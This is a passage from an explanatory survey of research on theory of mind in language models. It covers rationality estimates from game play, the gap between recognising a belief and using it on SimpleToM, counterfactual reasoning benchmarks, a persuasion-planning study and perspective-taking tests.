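Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one case, the only agent that knew which table to use wrote to a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the teammate it could reach. In another, an agent repeatedly asked its partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter. Room restrictions are private, so the agent may not have known about this one at first. The first case is therefore a clearer failure to act well on what an agent knew.

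### A scale from random to rational

Players are rarely either perfectly rational or completely random. Economists often describe the range in between with the logit choice model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its expected utility). Written out in full, the probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(λ × U(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(λ × U(b)) over all available actions b

where U(a) is the expected utility of a, and λ (lambda) is zero or more. The higher λ is, the more reliably the player picks the better action.

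If there are two actions, with utilities of 3 and 1, the formula for the better action simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2λ)).

| λ | Chance of choosing the better action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 2.5 | 99% |

In a game, each action's utility depends on what the other players do. If every player chooses according to the formula, given how the others choose, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. As λ grows, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

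Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, used this model to study seven language models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The models played 1,855 games in all. These included an auction as a control task and four games meant to test different social abilities:

- In Strategic Claim, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. An unchallenged bluff earns the claimed number plus 2, but a bluffer who gets caught loses 4.
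- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players can exchange messages before each round.
- In Say the Same Thing, two players start with different words and try to arrive at the same one.
- In Text-Dixit, one player gives a clue to one of six surreal scenes and predicts how confident the other will be in their guess.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun give the range of their λ estimates as 0.05 to 1.10, compared with 1.0 to 2.5 for people in earlier experiments. In Strategic Claim, the estimates ran from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini to 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 scored 1.10 and the other six models scored 0.01, which is below their stated range.

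These low figures don't necessarily mean that the models chose almost at random. Pechon-Elkins and Chun point out that λ is hard to estimate near an equilibrium, where the available actions are about equally good. In an extreme case, a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who plays each move with equal probability, every move has an expected utility of zero. The formula then gives each move a probability of one third whatever λ is, so a perfectly rational player would look the same as a random one.

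That can't explain the prisoner's dilemma results, because the models were far from the equilibrium, which is to defect in every round. They cooperated in 88% of the opening rounds and 70% of rounds 9 and 10. The more likely cause is that Pechon-Elkins and Chun treated each round as a separate game. In a single round, if the partner cooperates, a player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting always earns more, so the formula never gives cooperation a probability above 50%, and the best fit for a model that usually cooperates is a λ of zero.

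But cooperating can be sensible when the game is repeated. Two players who keep cooperating earn 3 points each per round, while two who keep defecting earn 1 each. The λ estimate can't distinguish a model that cooperates to earn these higher payoffs from one that chooses at random. For the same reason, Kimi K2's high λ suggests that it often defected, although Pechon-Elkins and Chun link the high value to sustained cooperation.

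Another problem with the comparison with people is that λ depends on the size of the payoffs. If a game awarded ten times as many points and everyone behaved as before, the estimated λ would be a tenth as large. Pechon-Elkins and Chun took the human figures from other experiments and describe the comparison as approximate.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also compared the models' bluffing with an equilibrium prediction. When players had a low number, they bluffed 52% of the time in the first two rounds and 35% in the last two, close to the predicted 34%. But Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge that their prediction is a rough approximation to an equilibrium. It assumes that opponents challenge only claims of 5 or 6, in which case a player with a 1 could claim 4 every time and collect 6 points. The move towards 34% is therefore weak evidence that the models were becoming more rational.

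Pechon-Elkins and Chun also rated the models' performance in each game. Ratings for Text-Dixit and Strategic Claim had a correlation of −0.95, so models good at one were almost always bad at the other. The researchers suggest a trade-off between empathy and adversarial reasoning. The correlation stayed strong whichever model they left out, but there were only seven models. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, which they class as reasoning models, came top in Text-Dixit and bottom in Strategic Claim, so the pattern might instead reflect how these two were trained.

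The models' play also depended on the wording of the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with a low number 59% of the time under the original instructions, which used words like "claim" and "challenge". When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same game in formal language or gave only the payoffs, it never bluffed. A rational player who understood the game would choose based on the payoffs, which had not changed. An estimate of λ from one prompt may therefore be of little use for predicting how the model would play under another.

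### Recognising a belief and using it

A model can also fail to use a person's belief when predicting what that person will do. The SimpleToM stories test whether a model attributes rationality to people, which means expecting them to act sensibly on what they believe. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that contains mouldy chips and walks to the cashier. The model answers separate questions about what she is aware of, what she will do, and whether paying was reasonable.

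Gu and colleagues had language models write 3,600 such stories and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. They tested 21 models, the newest being GPT-5.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
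| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% on judgement is far below chance, because it usually called the person's action unreasonable, as if they had known what the reader knows. The ambiguity of "reasonable" may partly explain this, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea even if Mary can't be expected to know they are mouldy. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, and most models did badly on that too.

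In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, from October 2026, Saxena and colleagues found an even larger gap in a small model. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Its average over all three types of question, 51.5%, hides this difference. Its behaviour score rose to 63.2% when the prompt included a reminder of what the person knew.

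The size of the gap depends on the method. Gu and colleagues tested a model of the same name and found a gap of about 50 points instead of 70, with scores of 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behaviour.

### A missing ability, or one the model did not use

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or it may have the relevant knowledge but not apply it unless the prompt calls for it.

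The effect of reminders suggests that the models can infer what others believe but don't use it. Gu and colleagues reminded three larger models of their own answers to the awareness question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1%. A model that couldn't infer an action from a belief would not have improved so much. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had little effect, raising Claude's behaviour score by only two points.

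One of GPT-4o's answers shows how a model can fail to use its ability to reason about what others know. In the story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning covered the danger but not whether the neighbour knew about the snake, and it concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

Other results suggest that some abilities are missing, or at least harder to bring out. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o scored only 42.2% on judgement. Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a benchmark that tracks how people's mental states change over several scenes. They gave three small models tables listing those mental states, but the best, Qwen2.5-7B, scored only 42.2%, and GPT-oss-20B scored 14.5%. Saxena and colleagues warn against firm conclusions in either direction, because a successful prompt may supply knowledge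 that the model lacked, and the failure of a few prompts doesn't prove that no prompt would work.

In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what a reminder does. They tested Jev, a model that selects from a list of options instead of writing text, on 200 SimpleToM behaviour questions.

| What the prompt added | Correct behaviour predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
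| The awareness question, without an answer | 80.5% |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |

About two thirds of the improvement came from the question alone. Even when the reminder gave the opposite of Jev's own answer, Jev was more accurate than with no reminder. Much of the benefit for Jev therefore seems to come from pointing out that awareness matters. But three of the four similar models that Chung and colleagues tested did worse with the question added.

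The study also exposes a flaw in SimpleToM. The correct answer to every awareness question is "No", because every story is about somebody who doesn't know something. When Chung and colleagues put a fixed "No" in the prompt in place of Jev's own answers, Jev made the same 200 choices. The reminder therefore worked just as well without any reasoning about the story.

This also casts doubt on the high awareness scores. A model that always answered "No" would get 100% without recognising anyone's mental state. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models that Gu and colleagues tested, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. A tendency to answer "No" would explain this better than superior insight. The gap between recognising a belief and using it may be smaller than it looks, because some models may not be recognising the belief at all. Control stories, such as one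 where Mary opens the can and looks inside, would help to settle this.

Reasoning models have not clearly closed the gap. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview did best in the study by Gu and colleagues, but GPT-5 predicted behaviour slightly less well than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model without built-in reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and finds that the reasoning models generally do no better on theory of mind tasks. Limiting how long the reasoning models reasoned improved their scores, and asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved theirs, which suggests that a moderate amount of reasoning works best.

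Few results are available for newer models. Chung and colleagues tested several on 891 SimpleToM questions and reported a single score across all question types. GPT-5.6-Luna, from 2026, scored 49.7%, and the July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67.0%. The much older GPT-4o-mini scored 57.7%, so newer models were not reliably better. But the models had to reply with only an option's label, which left little room for reasoning, and the study did not include the strongest models of December 2026. The pooled score also can't show whether these models still recognise beliefs better than they use them.

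## Counterfactual reasoning: what would happen if things were different

Mary, the shopper in the SimpleToM story, will pay for her mouldy Pringles because she thinks they are fine. One way to predict this is to ask what it would make sense for her to do if they really were fine. This is a counterfactual question, and some psychologists think people understand false beliefs by answering such questions.

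Counterfactual reasoning means changing one fact, keeping everything that doesn't depend on it the same, and working out the result. The second step is the easiest to skip, and many test questions don't show whether someone has skipped it.

### Two ways to answer "what if"

Marie is walking to the swimming pool in her swimsuit when a rainstorm soaks her. She gets to the pool, jumps in, and is now all wet. If it hadn't rained, would she be wet or dry?

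If it had not rained, Marie would still have jumped into the pool, so she would be wet. But someone could instead reason that people are usually dry when it isn't raining, and answer "dry". Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner (2014), in *Basic Conditional Reasoning*, call this second strategy basic conditional reasoning. It keeps the permanent features of the story, such as Marie being a girl, and drops all the temporary ones, including her jump into the pool.

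Nearly all adults answer "wet". Five-year-olds gave that answer only about 18% of the time, and twelve-year-olds 88%. Adults who get the question without the story also say "dry", so the general rule itself is reasonable. The children's mistake is to apply it when the story already determines the answer.

Leahy and colleagues make the difference precise using the philosopher David Lewis's logic of counterfactuals, which compares possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. P stands for the story's permanent facts, N for its temporary facts, and A for the supposition that it didn't rain. A contradicts N, because N includes the rain, but doesn't contradict P.

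- A basic conditional reasoner considers the worlds where P and A are true, and picks the ones most like the real world. People in the real world are mostly dry when it isn't raining, so Marie is dry.
- A counterfactual reasoner starts from the worlds where P and N are true, which are the story as told, and then finds the worlds most like those in which A is true. Marie still jumps into the pool in these worlds, so she is wet.

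The two strategies often give the same answer. In a 1996 experiment, children watched a puppet called Carol leave dirty footprints on a clean floor, and said what the floor would be like if she had taken her shoes off. Three-quarters of three-year-olds and 87% of four-year-olds correctly said it would be clean. The experimenters concluded that children this young can reason counterfactually. But floors usually stay clean when people take off dirty shoes, so the general rule also predicts a clean floor.

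A story about sweets distinguishes the strategies. A mother puts sweets on the top shelf, which her son can reach but her small daughter can't, and the boy takes them to his room. Children are then asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead. The correct answer is that they would still be on the shelf. Children between about three and six got this wrong 94% of the time. Their most common answer was the girl's room, where she takes any sweets she can reach.

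The same children could combine the facts about the shelf and the girl's height. When the mother had put the sweets on the top shelf and nobody had come yet, most of them correctly said where the sweets would be if the girl came. That supposition doesn't contradict anything in the story, so they had no reason to ignore which shelf the sweets were on. English grammar marks a similar difference. *Pragmatic skills predict online counterfactual comprehension* (Kulakova and Nieuwland, 2016) gives the example that "If Mary tossed tails, she won" leaves open what Mary tossed, while "If Mary had tossed tails, she would have won" implies that she didn't toss tails.

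Psychologists disagree about when children master true counterfactuals. Francis and Gibson (2023), in *A plausible role of imagination in pretend play*, cite evidence for age six, but also a study in which four- and five-year-olds succeeded on a physical cause-and-effect task. *How children and adults keep track of real information when thinking counterfactually* raises the possibility that some errors occur because children lose track of which situation is real and which is only supposed, rather than because their inference is faulty.

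AI researchers also use "counterfactual task" to mean a familiar task with altered rules, such as arithmetic in base nine, but such tasks mainly test cognitive flexibility.

### Whether false beliefs require counterfactuals

In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) argue that people normally predict what others will do by looking at the facts and working out what there is good reason to do. If Max wants his chocolate and it is in the cupboard, he has a good reason to go there. Young children already reason this way.

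The method fails when somebody moves the chocolate while Max is away, because the facts now give him a reason to go to the new place. Perner and colleagues propose that older children and adults keep the method but add a supposition. Based on the events Max has witnessed, these older reasoners suppose that the chocolate is still in its old place. If it were, Max would have good reason to look there, so they predict that he will.

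Two rival theories don't involve counterfactual reasoning. In the first, children learn a rule that people who didn't see an object move think it is where it was before. In the second, children imagine being Max and see what they would do. Max isn't supposing anything he knows to be false, so children who imagine being him don't have to either.

Perner and colleagues tested these theories with a new version of the sweets story. The boy takes the sweets from the top shelf but stoops on the way back to his room, and his mother mistakes him for his sister. The researchers asked children where the mother thinks the sweets are. A child who imagined being the mother would reason that the girl can't reach the top shelf, so the sweets must still be there. Instead, children tended to say the girl's room, the same mistake they made on the counterfactual question. In an easier story, they tended to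 get both questions right.

This favours the counterfactual theory over the idea that children imagine being the mother. But the belief question and the counterfactual question both require children to remember that the girl can't reach the shelf. Children who fall back on "the girl takes sweets to her room" will get both wrong, whether or not they use counterfactuals to understand beliefs.

### Which ability comes first

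Children's scores on counterfactual and false-belief questions are strongly correlated, but the counterfactual questions tend to be easier. This may be because they were usually about physical things, such as whether a floor would be clean, and children may learn to reason about physical things before they can reason about minds. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes an experiment that removed this difference by making both kinds of question about a person's reasons.

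In one story, Roy hears Betty say that she wants to write a letter to a friend. While he is in the garden, Betty's father tells her to do her homework. Roy comes back and sees her writing. The false-belief question is why, in Roy's view, she is writing, and the counterfactual question is why she would have been writing if her father hadn't told her to do her homework. The answer to both is to write a letter.

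Among six-year-olds, about a third got both the counterfactual question and the false-belief question right, a third got both wrong, and a third tended to get only the counterfactual question right. Hardly any got only the false-belief question right. By age eight, most children got both right. Byrne reports a very similar pattern in autistic children, though at a somewhat later age.

Based on these figures, about two-thirds of the six-year-olds got the counterfactual question right and one-third got the false-belief question right. If the two abilities were unrelated, multiplying these proportions would give the share of children in each group.

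| Counterfactual question | False-belief question | Six-year-olds | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | About a third | 22% |
| Wrong | Wrong | About a third | 22% |
| Right | Wrong | About a third | 44% |
| Wrong | Right | Almost none | 11% |

More children got both right or both wrong than would be expected if the abilities were unrelated, so the abilities seem to be linked. But the nearly empty last row is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because only about one child in nine would be there even if the abilities were unrelated.

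Byrne takes the results as strong support for the view that imagining how things could have been different is the basis for understanding other people's perspectives. This view predicts the ordering, but the ordering would also appear if the false-belief question were simply harder. To answer it, a child has to remember Betty's first reason and also keep track of what Roy missed.

The story also shares a weakness with the dirty-shoes experiment, because a child can answer both questions by recalling what Betty said at the start. The same approach fails for Marie, who was dry at the start. The six-year-olds who got Betty's story right may therefore not have been reasoning counterfactually in the strict sense.

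Executive functions, the skills people use to control their thoughts and actions, could also explain the link, because both questions require a child to hold two versions of events in mind, ignore the real one, and switch between them. Francis and Gibson tested 189 children with an average age of 4.8 years and found that these skills helped to predict their counterfactual reasoning. Kulakova and Nieuwland suggest that communication matters too, since a child has to understand why somebody would ask about something that isn't true.

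Ferguson and Smith (2026), in *Eye-Tracking the Production of Counterfactual Alternatives to Narrative Events in Autistic Adults*, asked 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults how the accidents in short stories could have turned out differently. The autistic adults were slower to start speaking, but they had no more trouble with these questions than with questions about what had actually happened. Ferguson and Smith also cite a brain-recording study in which the two groups processed counterfactual stories alike despite differing in theory of mind.

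These findings fit the idea that counterfactual reasoning is necessary but not sufficient for understanding other minds, but they fit equally well with the idea that the two abilities are separate. Finding people who understand false beliefs but can't reason counterfactually would be strong evidence against the first idea. Experimenters could also train children on counterfactuals alone and see whether their false-belief scores improved.

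Whatever order children acquire these abilities in, a language model may acquire them in a different one. The shortcut for the Sally story involves no counterfactual, so a high false-belief score isn't evidence that a model can reason counterfactually, which has to be tested separately.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose story branches according to the player's choices. The game shows what happens on each branch, so the correct answer to "what if she had refused?" comes from the script instead of somebody's opinion. The models saw only one branch. Because there are many guides to the game online, Huang and colleagues replaced character and place names to make memorised answers harder to use.

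Fifty of the 532 questions were counterfactual. Each question had six options, so guessing would score 17%. The five wrong options were designed to catch particular mistakes, such as trusting a facial expression or blaming someone's personality for what the situation made them do.

| | Intent | Behaviour prediction | Counterfactual | 95% interval for counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 88% | 88% | 76–94% |
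| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 67% | 62% | 48–74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 72% | 56% | 42–69% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 74% | 50% | 37–63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 63% | 46% | 33–60% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73% | 59% | 36% | 24–50% |

GPT-4o's fall from 85% to 50% is large partly because intent was its best category. To get bigger samples, Huang and colleagues compared 272 questions about intent, behaviour and emotion with 145 that were either counterfactual or asked what had led to an outcome. GPT-4o scored 78% on the first group and 54% on the second. Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025, fell only from 73% to 68%, which was not a statistically significant difference. People's scores fell by a similar amount, from 91% to 87%. Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage, though, because Huang and colleagues used other Gemini models to write the questions.

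GPT-4o also received only 32 still frames without sound, while Gemini 3 Pro and the human participants had the full video and audio. Removing the sound lowered Gemini 3 Pro's overall score by about six points, so missing dialogue could explain some of GPT-4o's errors, particularly when the consequences of a choice depend on what somebody said.

In one scene, a negotiator can send away a police helicopter or keep it there. The clip shows him sending it away, and the question is what would have followed most directly if he had refused. In the game, the other character comes under more psychological pressure if the helicopter stays. GPT-4o instead chose an option about the wind from the rotor blades, based on how real police teams operate. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the logic of the scene. It might also be a reasonable prediction that the game's writers didn't choose,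 although people's 88% accuracy shows that they could usually work out the intended answers.

Wei, Ni and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion in *MovieGraph-ToM*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their questions about 30 films form trees, in which each answer leads to a different follow-up question. A model first takes one path through the tree. The testers then ask the follow-up questions it didn't reach, beginning with a phrase such as "Assuming the previous answer was X". The ten models' scores on these questions ranged from 0.83 for a small LLaVA model to 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wei and colleagues conclude that models can reason from a false premise, using a logical ability that is separate from memorised facts.

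| | SocialReasonBench | MovieGraph-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to suppose | A character made a different choice | A different answer to the last question was right |
| What it has to work out | What happens on a branch it hasn't seen | The answer to a follow-up question |
| How it answers | One of six options, five of them traps | By choosing options or in its own words |
| Scores | 22% to 62% | 0.83 to 0.92 |

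The difference probably arises because the two benchmarks test different things. Model strength is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, scored 0.88 on the film questions.

Suppose a film shows a man hiding a letter because he is ashamed of it. A follow-up question could be how he would feel if his wife found the letter, given that he had hidden it to protect her instead. A model could answer "worried" from general knowledge about husbands and secrets. It wouldn't have to work out which other events in the film would stay the same, so basic conditional reasoning would be enough.

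The film scores also closely track the models' overall accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 0.893 on questions with assumed premises and 89.8% overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.918 and 92.0%. This suggests that adding "Assuming the previous answer was X" did not make the questions much harder, and that the score mostly reflects how well a model answers questions about films.

The answer format probably matters too. Across all of MovieGraph-ToM, GPT-4o-mini got 93.8% of single-choice questions right but only 35.4% of multiple-choice questions. Wei and colleagues attribute the lower score to well-crafted wrong options, which SocialReasonBench has in every question. But the multiple-choice questions may have several right answers, as the name suggests. A model would then have to find all of them, which would lower its score even if the wrong options were weak. For answers in the model's own words, another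 language model determined 70% of the mark, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge may introduce bias.

Neither benchmark is built around stories like Marie's, where a general rule gives a different answer from counterfactual reasoning. SocialReasonBench comes closer, because some of its traps catch models that rely on outside knowledge over what the scene shows. But a model could still get the helicopter question right by applying the general rule that refusing a tense person's request makes them more tense. A fairer comparison would ask the same models both kinds of question about the same clips, and include stories in which the general rule fails.

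### Choosing what to tell someone

Before Tom begs Ana to skip the gym, he can ask himself what she would think if he did. This is counterfactual planning, which means choosing what to tell someone by working out how it would change their choice. Strictly speaking, Tom's supposition is about the future and doesn't contradict anything he knows, so it resembles the question about the girl and the sweets that young children could answer. It is still difficult because he has to imagine one change in Ana's mind while keeping track of everything else she believes and wants.

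*Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a persuasion game designed to test this ability, which o3 later played. The game has three proposals and nine facts about their effects. The persuader knows all nine facts, but the partner is missing four. Learning only a particular two of these would lead the partner to choose the persuader's favourite proposal, but learning all four would lead to a different choice, so a persuader who reveals everything loses.

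Suppose the proposals are AI policies, and the partner wants faster development, more safety and more public trust. Each proposal gains a point for every effect the partner likes and loses one for every effect the partner dislikes. The persuader wants proposal A.

| What the partner has learned | A | B | C | Partner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
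| Also that B speeds up development and increases trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Revealing facts at random rarely works. The persuader has to mention both helpful facts and avoid both harmful ones, while the other five make no difference. For n random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both helpful facts come up among the remaining seven. The result is highest, at 7.5%, with six picks.

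In the 2025 study, people did 11% better than OpenAI's o1-preview when they had to find out what the partner knew and wanted. When the game displayed this information, o1-preview did better than people. Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal model of other minds, which leads them, for instance, to ask about preferences before trying to persuade.

In the 2026 follow-up with o3, the partner was either the program described earlier or a person. Some people played a role with assigned preferences, and others used their own.

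| Partner | Persuader | Success when the partner's mind was hidden | Success when the game displayed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |

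When the program's mind was hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts. The o3 model asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, so it often gave away too much. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on associating situations with persuasive strategies, and they found no evidence that it plans with a causal model of its partner.

The 65% success rate complicates this conclusion. When o3 was given its partner program's beliefs and preferences, it was about three times as good as people at choosing what to reveal, the step that most resembles counterfactual reasoning. It did poorly when it had to find out those beliefs and preferences itself. Moore and colleagues also separate these two steps, but they argue that o3 could have chosen what to reveal by matching facts to the partner's preferences. In the example above, a persuader could win with the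 rule "say what the partner will like about A and dislike about the others", without calculating how any choice would change. They also accept that o3's failure when the partner's beliefs and preferences were hidden could come from limits in memory or multi-step planning, or from the partner never volunteering information.

When human role-players' preferences were hidden, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game but still won 51% of the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that if the program had made the choices after the same conversations, o3 would have won only 2% of the games. Human persuaders would also have won 2%, so neither o3 nor the humans were doing the planning that the game was designed to measure.

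Rhetoric is only part of the explanation. Across the role-playing games, people made a different choice from the program 39% of the time. In about half of these cases, the two choices looked equally good given the information the partner had. The program always kept its first choice in a tie, while a person could go along with the persuader without any apparent loss. In the other half, the person's choice was actually better for them than the program's.

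The results with human partners are also less certain than those with the program. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of the 413 role-playing games because the partner's first choice didn't match the assigned preferences, and o3's 94% comes from only 18 games. When the partner's mind was hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant in either experiment with human partners. The newest model tested was o3, from April 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the leading models of December 2026 would ask more questions before trying to persuade.

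## Perspective switching: keeping one's own view and another's apart

In MindGames, the persuader has to remember which facts the partner doesn't know. Keeping one's own view apart from another's takes several steps, and many tests check only one.

Suppose that on the Friday of the surprise party, Ana texts Tom to ask whether anything is happening that evening. Tom has to notice that her view of the evening differs from his. He then has to work out what she knows and write a reply that makes sense to someone who doesn't know about the guests. Finally, he has to return to his own view, because he still has to tell the guests about the new time.

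A solver can fail at any of these steps. Someone who doesn't notice the difference will mention the party, and someone who gets stuck in Ana's view will forget to message the guests. In the Sally story, asking where Sally will look tests the switch to her view, and asking where the chocolate really is tests the switch back to one's own.

### Seeing a thing and knowing how it looks

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective taking. Level 1 is judging whether someone can see an object, and level 2 is judging how it looks to them. Two people on opposite sides of a table can both see a number painted on it, but one sees a 6 and the other a 9. Children usually master level 2 later.

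Nested perspectives add a separate difficulty. Predicting where Sally will look takes one switch of perspective, while predicting where Anne thinks Sally will look takes two. If Anne moves the chocolate from the basket to the box while Sally secretly watches through a window, Sally will look in the box, but Anne will expect Sally to look in the basket. A solver that considers only what Sally saw, and not what Anne thinks Sally saw, will get the question about Anne wrong.

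Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tested level 2 perspective-taking with photographs of a toy monkey sitting behind a card. If the card reads "81", the model has to choose what the monkey sees from four options: "18" (scored as correct), "81" (the camera's view) and two distractors. The 103 models, which had up to 90 billion parameters, averaged 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and chose the camera's view 76% of the time.

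Wang and colleagues also tested 24 of the models on the parts of the task separately. The models averaged 90% on whether the monkey's view differs from the camera's, 26% on rotating the text with no monkey involved, and 10% on the full task. The researchers conclude that models have both abilities but can't combine them. But 26% is close to guessing, so most of these models had little rotation ability to combine. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fits the conclusion better, with 100% on the monkey's view, 51% on rotation and 34% on the full task.

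The answers counted as correct are also questionable. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright, with the monkey facing its back. The monkey would see a blank card, or a mirror image if the card were see-through. But their answers turn the text upside down, which is how it would look from across a table if the card lay flat. When a card read "q", one model chose "p", the mirror image, and they marked it wrong because they expected "b". The low accuracy is therefore hard to interpret, and even choosing the camera's view could be a reasonable guess when no option looks right.

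*Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to how multimodal models organise spatial information. It argues that they have the information they need, but not in a form that lets them change viewpoint. LLaVA 1.5 13B, an older model, failed when another viewpoint differed from the camera's, but succeeded once it had extra input tokens that represented rotation.

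### Treating one's own knowledge as shared

The typical mistake in perspective switching is the egocentric error, which means treating what one sees or knows as if the other person saw or knew it too. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, describe the standard demonstration, the Director Task. A participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, some of which the director can't see into. The director asks for "the small candle", but the smallest candle is in a slot the director can't see into. Some adults reach for it anyway, even though they can see that the director's view is blocked.

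Adults make more mistakes when they follow a director than in a control task where they follow a rule that excludes the same objects, so the difficulty isn't just ignoring certain objects.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, a game that models usually lose if they make egocentric errors. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they pick the same word without communicating. The task is named after Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating because the choices stand out.

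In one word set, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". Both players always know who knows whose profession, and the best choice depends on this:

- **Both know.** "Fabric" favours the tailor and "scalpel" the surgeon, so neither is an obvious place to meet. "Stitches" fits both jobs.
- **Only the tailor knows.** The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, but knows that the other player is aware of facing a surgeon. The surgeon should therefore pick "scalpel", and the tailor should expect this and pick it too.
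- **Neither knows.** The tailor can't expect a stranger to think of "fabric", and the surgeon can't expect a stranger to think of "scalpel". Both should pick "bicycle", a common word that has nothing to do with either job.

A player can find some of these answers without considering what the other knows. "Stitches" is the word most associated with the two professions together, so word association is enough when both players know. When only the tailor knows, a completely egocentric surgeon will pick "scalpel" and be right. The evidence for perspective switching therefore comes mainly from the tailor in the one-sided game, from both players when neither knows, and from success across all three conditions.

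"Bicycle" is also less obviously right than the other two answers. It is the only word unrelated to the rest, but "stitches" also stands out because it links "fabric" and "scalpel". Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people on the game, so it isn't clear which word people would choose.

### How models played the word game

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten word sets under three conditions and with three prompts, for a total of 1,260 games. In one prompt they asked the model only for a word, in another they asked it to think step by step, and in the third they asked it to consider what the other player knew and would do. Two players choosing at random would agree in a quarter of games and agree on the right word in one in 16.

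Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right word in nearly every game where one or both players knew the other's profession. The other models did much worse. Even when both players knew, most models failed to agree on the right word in more than half of their games.

When only one player knew, the models typically succeeded in 20–30% of games. A pair would score about the same if the surgeon always picked "scalpel" and the tailor picked at random. The player who knew more usually caused the failure by choosing a word for its own job or the shared word.

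When neither player knew, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games when given the prompt about the other player's knowledge, and almost never when given either of the other two prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly without that prompt about the other player's knowledge.

Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro look for errors in the written reasoning from lost games. When neither player knew the other's job, the most common error was egocentric: players chose the word for their own job as if it would stand out to anyone. When only one knew, the models most often ignored or misstated what the other player knew. One model playing a tailor wrote "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor", although its prompt said the surgeon didn't know. When both knew, the models more often made odd associations or invented a goal, such as choosing an original word.

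In many lost games, the model correctly described both players' knowledge in its reasoning but still chose badly, like the models that recognised Mary's mistaken belief and then mispredicted what she would do. In some games that models won when both players knew, they mentioned only the meanings of the words in their reasoning. This was more common among models that did badly overall.

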